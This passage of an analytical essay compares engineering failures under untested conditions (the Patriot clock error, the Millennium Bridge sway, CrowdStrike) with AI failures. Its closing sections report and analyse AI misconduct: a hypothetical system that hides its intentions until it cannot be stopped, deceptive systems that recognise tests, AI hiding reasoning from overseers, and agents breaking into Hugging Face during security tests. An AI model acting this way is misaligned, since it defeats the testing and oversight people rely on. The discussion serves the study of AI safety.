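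The main change in the environment was how long the system ran. The Patriot's designers had intended it for Europe, where crews would move it often to avoid detection and run it for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War, batteries stood in fixed positions and ran for days. Their targets were also faster than the aircraft and cruise missiles the designers had expected, which flew at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. The shift in the range gate is proportional to the target's speed, so with a gate of the same size, the system could have run for about 50 hours before the error mattered against a target at that speed, far longer than crews were expected to run it in one place.

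### Two weeks of warning

The Army received the Israeli measurements on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. American commanders had not used data recorders on their own Patriots, because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. But they considered the Israeli experience atypical and assumed that other crews did not run the system for eight hours at a time.

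On 21 February, the Patriot project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate. The office did not say how many hours that meant, and officials had not used the Israeli data to calculate it. GAO found that the corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) show that it had reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates can be right, because the software still had to be taken from its point of arrival to the battery.

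The failure might have been prevented if the warning had included a maximum running time. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so crews who restarted every few hours would have had almost no timing error. The designers were known to have expected short running times, but GAO mentions no document that set a maximum.

The fault was also easier to find by calculation than the one in Ariane 5. A programmer who knew how the software converted time could have produced GAO's table without a radar or a missile, but someone first had to ask what would happen if the system ran for days. GAO's auditors confirmed the Army's explanation by examining the program and repeating the key calculations.

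### The Millennium Bridge

The Millennium Bridge is a slender, three-span suspension footbridge over the Thames. Up to 100,000 people crossed it when it opened on 10 June 2000, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two engineers from Arup, which designed the bridge, describes how the deck swayed sideways when it was crowded and how the swaying died down when people left or stopped walking. Some people held on to the railings. The bridge closed two days after it opened.

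Arup then had people walk back and forth on single spans and measured the movement. Newland's *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* describes a test on the north span in which the organisers gradually added walkers. The sway increased only slightly until 166 people were walking on the span, which has room for perhaps 700. Then the sway grew so suddenly and violently that the organisers stopped the test.

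The tests showed that each walker pushes the deck sideways with an average force proportional to the deck's own sideways speed:

F = k × V

The push is in the direction the deck is already moving, so it adds energy to the sway. Friction and other losses within the structure remove energy, an effect engineers call damping. They express it as a percentage of critical damping, the smallest amount that would stop the bridge from swinging back and forth.

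### The critical number of walkers

Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, published the results of Arup's research. From that work, Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, take a formula for the number of walkers at which the bridge becomes unstable:

N = 4πcfM / (μk)

Here c is the damping as a fraction of critical damping, f is the frequency of the sideways swing in cycles per second, and M is the effective mass in that motion. Low and Burnton suggest 300 newton-seconds per metre for k. The factor μ accounts for the deck moving less near the ends of a span, and is ½ for walkers spread evenly along a typical span.

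The formula compares the power that walkers supply with the power that damping removes. Power is force times speed, so a walker in the middle of the span supplies kV², and N walkers spread along it supply NμkV². Damping removes 4πcfMV². The sway grows if the walkers supply more than damping removes. Both amounts are proportional to V², so whether the sway grows does not depend on its size.

A rough check of the formula can use a mass of 113,000 kg and a frequency of 1.03 cycles per second, both from later simulations of the bridge. The formula then gives about 98 walkers if damping is 1% of critical, and about 195 if it is 2%. The 166 walkers in the test lie between these results. Damping is hard to know in advance. Newland puts the original damping at 1% or less, while the later simulations assumed about 2%.

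Each walker cancels an equal share of the damping. With a critical number of 166, half the damping remains with 83 people walking and about a tenth with 150. Above 166 the damping is negative, and any sway grows exponentially. If damping started at 1.7%, 200 walkers would double the sway about every half minute. This is the same kind of feedback as in the microphone and loudspeaker, and it ends when people can no longer walk normally. Low and Burnton add that the sway did not always start as soon as the crowd passed the critical number, and sometimes seemed to need a trigger, possibly a gust of wind.

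### Dampers instead of a stiffer bridge

Arup could have made the bridge stiff enough that walkers could not make it sway, but that would have ruined the slim design. Arup's researchers considered any sideways frequency below about 1.3 cycles per second vulnerable, and the centre span's lowest was 0.49. Frequency grows with the square root of stiffness, so raising it almost threefold would have required about nine times the stiffness, and more than ten times after allowing for the weight of the added structure.

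The engineers instead added damping by installing 37 viscous dampers, devices that resist movement with a force proportional to its speed and turn the energy into heat. This counteracts the walkers, who push in the direction of the movement and add energy to it. The engineers also fitted heavy masses on springs that move against the bridge's motion, mostly as a precaution against vertical vibration.

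According to Newland, Arup aimed to raise sideways damping from 1% or less to between 15% and 20% of critical. The critical number of pedestrians is proportional to damping, so an increase from 1% to 15% raises it fifteenfold. Arup sized the dampers for a deck more crowded than on opening day, when the density peaked at about 1.3 to 1.5 people per square metre. According to Ingenia, the slowest sideways movement of the centre span required damping of over 20%. On 30 January 2002, a crowd of 2,000 walked across three times at different speeds, and the movement was typically less than a sixth of the agreed limit. The bridge reopened in February, after work that cost several million dollars, according to ENR's *New Explanation Given for London's Wobbling Millennium Bridge After Two Decades*.

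### Were people walking in step?

Arup's engineers attributed the sway to synchronised walking. In their account, a few steps happen to coincide and move the deck slightly, people find it more comfortable to walk in time with the movement, and their combined push makes the sway larger. The bridge became a textbook example of synchronisation.

Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, dispute this. Suppose two people step at the same moment, one pushing the deck to the left and the other equally hard to the right. If the deck moves left during the step, the leg pushing right becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the leg pushing left leans further and pushes more. The two forces no longer cancel, and on average the difference is in the direction the deck is moving. Walkers can therefore add to the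 sway while keeping their own rhythm.

Their formula has the same structure as Arup's:

N = −c₀ / σ

where c₀ is the bridge's own damping coefficient and σ is the average damping that each walker adds, which is negative if the walker feeds energy into the sway. The researchers tested it with three computer models of walkers. In one model the walkers could not synchronise, but the bridge still became unstable. In the other two, people began to walk in step only after the sway had started to grow.

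Observations of other bridges support Belykh and colleagues. They found little evidence of synchronised steps among almost 30 bridges that have swayed under crowds, and the most definitive study estimated that only 20% of the crowd walked in time with the deck. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, a crowd caused two sideways movements at once, and neither matched the average walking rhythm. Video of the Millennium Bridge shows people's upper bodies swaying together, but Belykh and colleagues know of none that shows their feet in step.

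We can't tell which explanation is right from the critical number of walkers, because the predictions of the synchronised-walking model in *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges* also closely match the tests on the bridge. We can't tell from the test with 166 people either, because the organisers had told them to walk at the pace that matched the bridge's sway. In one model based on the newer explanation, walkers add energy to the sway if they balance relative to the fixed surroundings, but remove it if they balance relative to the moving deck. There is limited laboratory evidence that people balance relative to the surroundings.

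I find the newer account more convincing on how the sway starts, mainly because of the observations on other bridges. The dampers work under either account, since Arup had measured the walkers' force directly. The difference matters more for bridges that swing slowly. Belykh and colleagues warn that these may be unsafe, and Arup's own tests had already found no lower limit to the vulnerable frequencies. A designer who believed in synchronisation might consider a bridge that swings 0.4 times per second safe, because few people would slow their steps enough to match it.

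### A limit missing from the design rules

The bridge matched its design, and its vertical movements were within the predicted limits. The change on opening day was the number of people walking on it. No document gave a maximum number, because engineers had no way to calculate one. Crowds had made a German footbridge sway by 1972 and a road bridge in Auckland in 1975, but these cases were little known, and nobody had measured how hard people push on a moving deck. In June 2000, *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway*, in the trade magazine Bridge Design & Engineering, still described the phenomenon as previously unrecognised.

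Reading the drawings would therefore not have revealed the fault, because they contained the bridge's mass and stiffness but not k, which described pedestrians. Years of safe use would not have revealed it either if crowds had stayed below the critical size.

Designers can now calculate the limit and choose it in advance with the client, who pays for any dampers. Arup designed the repairs in London for two people per square metre over the whole deck. Low and Burnton report a limit of half a person per square metre for the IJburg cycle bridge in Amsterdam, where few pedestrians were expected.

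## Is this a problem of all technology?

The Ariane 5 rocket, the Patriot battery and the Millennium Bridge contained no machine learning, but each failed in conditions that its engineers had not tested. These cases support a general argument:

1. Engineers can test a product in only a finite number of conditions.
2. People then use it in other conditions.
3. Some products turn small differences in conditions into large differences in behaviour.
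4. Surprises under changed conditions therefore belong to technology in general, and AI is one example.

This argument establishes only that the problem is not unique to AI. It leaves open whether AI needs special concern and whether ordinary engineering remedies are enough.

Limited testing is also a bigger problem for some products than for others. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as rain or no rain, have about a million combinations (2²⁰), and trying them all at one per minute would take two years. Engineers rarely need to try them all. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five, for example, so one test covers every smaller load. Engineers can rely on that test because they have a theory of which changes put more strain on the beam, but such a theory is often missing for learned models. When Guan and Zhou tested a pathology model at two new hospitals, it kept its accuracy at the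 hospital whose images had changed more by one of their measures.

### Who comes close to making the argument

After the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that small failures in separate parts can combine in ways that operators don't expect or understand. Tight coupling means that one event follows another so quickly that nobody has time to intervene.

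Perrow's theory applies even when conditions haven't changed, because parts also break in ordinary use. It describes Waymo's school-bus fault well, since a new prediction method interacted with an old rule. It does little to explain why an image classifier loses 11 points of accuracy on new photographs, because no part has broken.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a related view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly, but only as people and institutions adapted. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They argue mainly from the speed of adoption and hardly at all from what tests can cover. The Epic sepsis alarm fits their argument badly, because hundreds of hospitals were already using it when researchers in Michigan reported that it missed two thirds of cases.

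In *Interviews*, the researcher Vael Gates summarises 97 conversations with AI researchers about risks from advanced systems, held in February and March 2022. Nearly all the interviewees had submitted papers to two major conferences. They were split on whether highly intelligent systems would dangerously fail to do what their designers intended. Common objections were that normal development would solve such problems, that humans have similar problems with each other, and that developers would test systems and add safeguards before release. All these objections rest on seeing AI as fairly familiar, but none is that every technology fails under changed conditions.

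The interviews weren't designed to measure how many researchers believe that. Gates (2022) explains in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that the interviewer gave reasons for concern about long-term risks, so people mostly responded to those. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT was released, and opinions may have changed since.

In *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22*, the interviewee, a computational neuroscientist, accepts much of the general argument but considers AI a worse case. The researcher says that current tools break down in obvious places when people push them beyond their usual "box", and that tiny changes to an image can radically change a network's output. The researcher expects much worse from general AI, because it would interact with people over long periods instead of labelling a single image.

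### Why the other conclusions don't follow

How much concern a technology deserves depends on how often it fails, how much harm each failure does, and whether anyone can stop the failure in time. Bicycles and airliners both crash, for example, but only airliners carry flight recorders. We can't judge any of these factors from the fact that other technologies also fail.

Perrow recommended different policies for different risky technologies, weighing each one's potential for catastrophe against its benefits and the cost of alternatives. He wanted to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict marine shipping and DNA research, and improve others, such as chemical plants and air traffic control. Someone can therefore believe that accidents are normal and still think a particular technology is too dangerous to use.

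Whether ordinary remedies are enough depends on the cause of a failure. In *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, Santoro (2026) separates failures of information from failures of the AI system itself. His main example of bad information is a US missile strike that killed 165 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. According to a preliminary military investigation, a targeting database still listed the school as a military facility, at least ten years after that had stopped being true. Santoro argues that a human analyst using the database would have made the same mistake.

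This was a concept shift, because the database entry stayed the same while the right answer changed. The remedy is to check and update the records, whether or not AI helps choose the targets.

In Santoro's contrasting example, combatants misuse one civilian vehicle, and a system then classifies all similar vehicles as legitimate targets. Updating records would not fix this error, because the observation is accurate but the system draws an inference from it that no human analyst would make. Santoro recommends more research, stricter testing and greater transparency for failures of this kind.

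It isn't always clear which kind of failure has occurred. Santoro blames incomplete and inconsistent hospital records for the Epic alarm's poor results. But Epic's second version did much better on the same patients' records, so the original model was probably at fault.

The phrase "ordinary remedies" can also mean two things. If it means remedies that engineers already have, the Millennium Bridge is a counterexample, because Arup had to measure how hard walkers push on a moving deck before it could design the repair. If it means remedies that engineers will develop after investigating each new failure, the claim is more plausible, but someone still has to do that work, and people may be harmed before it is finished.

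### Limits that nobody wrote down

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject the idea that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology. They point out that automated planning, learning from feedback and software copying all have long histories. Any difference is therefore likely to be one of degree, and may be large for one property and small for another.

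Learned models come without a statement of the conditions in which they work. This has been proposed as a difference from other technologies, but some of those have lacked such a statement too. The Patriot missile system had no stated maximum running time, and the Millennium Bridge had no stated maximum crowd. Similarly, the design of the weather model FourCastNet gave no sign that copies trained without strong cyclones would barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa.

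The difference is clearer when engineers try to work out the limit afterwards. GAO's auditors could use the way the Patriot's software converted clock time to calculate how its error grew the longer it ran. To find the weather model's limit, researchers had to train versions of it on different data and run them on real storms. Writing down a range of conditions doesn't reliably show where the limit is, because the range Waymo had written down included the flooded road in San Antonio.

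A related difference is that engineers usually can't tell from a neural network's design how it will behave. The 50 classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained had the same design but behaved differently on some corrupted pictures. The neuroscientist in Gates's interviews considered this poor understanding a more fundamental obstacle than a lack of data or of better hardware.

A readable design doesn't guarantee predictable behaviour, though. The bridge's drawings didn't show the force that made it sway, and the rule that sent Waymo's cars past school buses was in the company's own software. In Carnegie Council's *Responsible AI & the Ethical Trade-offs of Large Models, with Sara Hooker*, Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, says that people have always wanted transparency from algorithms and that this is "not unique to large models". She also contributed to a paper that calls it essential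 to reverse the decline in transparency, so she evidently doesn't think the problem is acceptable just because it is old.

### Failures without an error message

Conventional software often stops when something goes wrong, whereas a wildlife classifier returns a label even for a picture it can't interpret. But conventional systems can also fail silently, as the Patriot did. An error message helps only if the rest of the system can use it. For example, Ariane 5's main computer processed an error message as flight data.

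Learned systems often lose accuracy gradually, which gives people more time to react. Most ImageNet classifiers were still right most of the time on new photographs, whereas a single number that was too large destroyed Ariane 5. But a gradual decline is also easier to miss, especially when the correct answers come late, as they do for sepsis alarms.

Some learned systems fail abruptly. One robot-arm model completed 97% of its usual tasks but almost none when testers asked it for a different object in the same scene.

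### Broad use and identical copies

A modern AI model accepts a far wider range of inputs than most machines do. Sienicki and Sienicki note that developers may not anticipate every use, and that new tools or instructions can change what a system can do. Evidence from one setup may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in another. Language models accept an especially wide range of inputs, and even rewording an input can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

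Breadth can also help. CLIP was probably more robust than most ImageNet models because its training pictures were varied. A narrow range of inputs does not guarantee reliability. The first version of Epic's alarm calculated one score from one kind of record and still did badly in Michigan.

Another proposed difference is that identical copies of a machine learning system share the same weaknesses, but this is also true of other technology. Waymo's cars repeated one another's mistakes at roadworks, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a shared model can spread the same weakness across many organisations. Ariane 5's backup unit also failed for the same reason as the identical main unit, and ordinary software can spread a fault much further.

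In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike explained that its program expected 21 values but received only 20. Tests and earlier updates accepted any value in the 21st place, so the program never read it. The July update was the first to require a particular value there, which made the program read past the end of its data and crash the computers. This was a distribution shift in conventional code, because every earlier input had the same setting in that field and the new one did not.

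### Systems that act

A system that acts can do more damage than one that only produces a label. But machines that act on the world, and even machines built to achieve an aim, existed long before AI. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of a thermostat, which responds to the temperature with a rule that may never change. Ariane 5's computer also had an aim, which was to keep the rocket on course.

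Unlike simpler technology, some AI systems can find methods that nobody gave them. OpenAI's agents, for example, didn't need a rule telling them to break into Hugging Face. A thermostat with a faulty sensor may overheat a room, but it won't look for another way to change the reading.

However, an AI system can behave in surprising ways without an elaborate aim. The CoinRun agent, for instance, did little better at collecting randomly placed coins than a program that just moved and jumped to the right.

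None of these properties clearly separates AI from earlier technology. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the combination matters more. A deployed system may interpret many kinds of instructions, plan, use tools, remember earlier results and run in many places at once. Each property can increase the effect of the others. A misunderstanding in a program that only writes text may produce a bad paragraph, but the same misunderstanding can result in lost files if the program has permission to delete them, and thousands of copies can repeat the mistake in thousands of places.

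Combining parts also gives engineers more places to intervene. If they let a system read a database but not change it, the system can't damage the records through that connection, whatever errors it makes. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki recommend evaluating the complete system, including its tools and permissions, instead of the model alone.

### What chaos does and doesn't prevent

Someone might go further and argue that complex machines are chaotic, so nobody can predict what they will do and more testing is pointless. This confuses particular outcomes with averages. In the logistic map at r = 4, nobody can say from a rounded measurement how large the population will be in 100 years. Yet for almost every starting point, the share of years in which it is below a tenth of its maximum is

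(2/π) × arcsin(√0.1) ≈ 20%

The formula holds because the angle θ in the substitution x = sin²θ spreads evenly over its range in the long run. Someone deciding how much food to store for bad years could use this figure without knowing when those years would come. The average stays correct despite the chaos, but it would be wrong if r changed, because the distribution would shift.

Chaos doesn't prevent control either. At r = 4, a population of exactly 0.75 stays at 0.75. A population of 0.751 moves to about 0.748, so the deviation doubles. Suppose that a controller can measure the population and slightly adjust r each year. Close to 0.75,

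next deviation ≈ −2 × deviation + 0.1875 × change in r

The controller can cancel the deviation by changing r by about 10.7 times the size of the deviation. For a population of 0.751, it raises r from 4 to 4.0107, and the next value is within 0.00001 of 0.75. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke published a general method of this kind in 1990. It uses the system's sensitivity, which gives small adjustments large effects. Engineers also stabilise systems that are unstable without being chaotic. Some fighter aircraft would quickly tumble without a computer that constantly corrects their flight. Dampers were enough to stabilise the Millennium Bridge.

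Such control needs frequent measurements and fast corrections. If a deviation doubles at every step, a delay of ten steps lets it grow about a thousandfold. A hospital that learns months later whether its alarms were right can't make corrections quickly.

This kind of control also doesn't help with a gap in the training data. The weather models trained without strong cyclones agreed with one another about Hurricane Lee and were all wrong, so there was no growing difference between their forecasts to damp.

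### The move from testing to freedom of action

Ariane 5's failure and the bridge's sway were expensive, but engineers could investigate them and try again. They might not be able to if a sufficiently capable AI system failed. *Context disaster*, an essay on the website Arbital about AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), argues that a system that behaves well during testing may stop doing so once it becomes more capable or gains more freedom.

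It compares testing to drawing balls from one barrel, which gives no statistical guarantee about the balls in a different barrel. It then gives reasons to expect an advanced AI's new barrel to be worse.

Its main example is an AI that tries to produce smiles. At first, it can only make people smile by doing its work well. Later it controls simple robots and discovers that it can tickle people, so the programmers block that method. When it becomes more intelligent, it works out that giving people heroin would count as making them happy, but that the programmers would stop it, so it behaves reassuringly until nobody can stop it.

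The essay expresses the danger of having more options in symbols. Let U be what the AI tries to maximise and V what people really value, with V = 0 if nobody runs the AI. Π₁ is the small set of plans available during testing and Π₂ the larger set available later. In simplified form, the danger is that

E[V | the plan in Π₁ with the highest expected U] > 0

E[V | the plan in Π₂ with the highest expected U] < 0

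where E means the expected value. The AI chooses in the same way both times. Arbital connects this with Goodhart's Curse, the tendency of a search for high values of U to find plans that U overrates.

More options are not always harmful, however. Suppose that a plan's score U equals its true value V plus an independent error, and that V and the error are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best-scoring of 10 plans has an average U of about 2.2 and an average V of about 1.1. For the best-scoring of 1,000 plans, the averages are about 4.6 and 2.3. With more plans, the score exaggerates the chosen plan's value by more, but the plan is also better. A disaster requires some of the highest-scoring plans to be harmful. For example, if the score counts smiles, giving people heroin would score highly.

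*My understanding of the alignment problem* describes a similar danger, "high-level distributional shift", in which a model stays competent in new conditions but uses its competence harmfully, for example by committing fraud once it can get away with it. CoinRun is a small, harmless version of this.

### What a passed test can tell us

The AI in Arbital's example also deliberately hides its intentions, which Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. This is a more serious problem for testing because the system itself makes the test unrepresentative.

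Arbital quotes an objection, formulated by the philosopher John Danaher, that rigorous tests in a restricted environment should establish whether an AI is safe before its release. Arbital replies that developers may skip the tests if they are in a hurry, or lower their standards if no system passes. The restricted environment may also fail to contain the AI, as happened in the security tests that reached real organisations in 2026. Even a properly conducted test may not distinguish a trustworthy system from one that is pretending to be trustworthy.

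Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, compares such a system to a con man who hopes to steal ten billion dollars tomorrow. Testing him today by asking for five-dollar bills would not expose him, because he would hand them over as an honest person would.

Suppose that a trustworthy system always passes, while a deceptive one fails each test independently with probability s. By Bayes' rule, passing 1,000 tests multiplies the odds that the system is trustworthy by 1 / (1 − s)¹⁰⁰⁰.

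| Chance that a deceptive system gives itself away in one test | Increase in the odds that the system is trustworthy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 23,000 times |
| 0.1% | 2.7 times |
| 0.01% | 1.1 times |
| 0% | None |

How much we can learn from testing therefore depends on how well the system can pretend. Passing many varied tests is strong evidence if the system would make even occasional mistakes in pretending, but no number of passes is evidence if it can recognise every test.

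Conventional products can be built to recognise tests too. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring the exhaust while driving. But engineers had designed this deception deliberately, and such measurements are safe. There may be no equally safe way to test a powerful AI with full freedom of action.

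Other technologies can also lack a realistic test. In 1985, the software engineer David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the American "Star Wars" missile defence programme. One of his reasons was that nobody could test its software realistically before a nuclear attack.

Danaher also worried that if an AI could pretend perfectly, no empirical evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky agrees that a system's short-term outward behaviour cannot rule one out, but thinks other evidence could help. For example, developers might record an AI's internal reasoning from the beginning and look for the first intention to hide something. This would work only if they could interpret the records and the AI had not already learned to conceal its reasoning.

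### Gradual release and limited permissions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations rarely give a new system control over important decisions all at once, so a system that misinterprets its instructions should fail in less important work first. They also regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

Gradual release works well against the problem of additional options, because each step adds only a few. In Arbital's example, the programmers learn from the tickling before the AI has access to heroin. They then need to correct the cause of the tickling, not just forbid it. Waymo's repeated trouble with school buses shows how easily a company can fix one cause and miss another. Gradual release works less well against deliberate deception, because the system could behave well at every step until it had enough freedom to resist correction.

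Engineers can restrict a system's permissions without knowing its goals. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that other routes may stay open, for instance if people or more powerful programs act on what the system writes. They also point out that mathematical results about power-seeking concern optimal behaviour in particular models and don't show that learned systems will seek power. The context-disaster argument therefore describes a possible failure whose probability depends on what kind of systems developers build.

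Researchers who take the argument seriously disagree about that probability. Rohin Shah, who leads artificial general intelligence safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in a December 2025 interview that he considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. They also discussed why success in aligning current systems is not strong evidence about superhuman ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are similarly limited evidence, because they were caught, whereas a more capable system might hide perfectly.

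Better experiments could narrow the disagreement. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra suggests to Narayanan that it would be useful to observe how well training on games, simulations and a company's internal work transfers to messier real-world tasks. She adds that such tests are hard to construct because outsiders don't know what the model was trained on. Developers could publish that information, or at least give it to independent testers.
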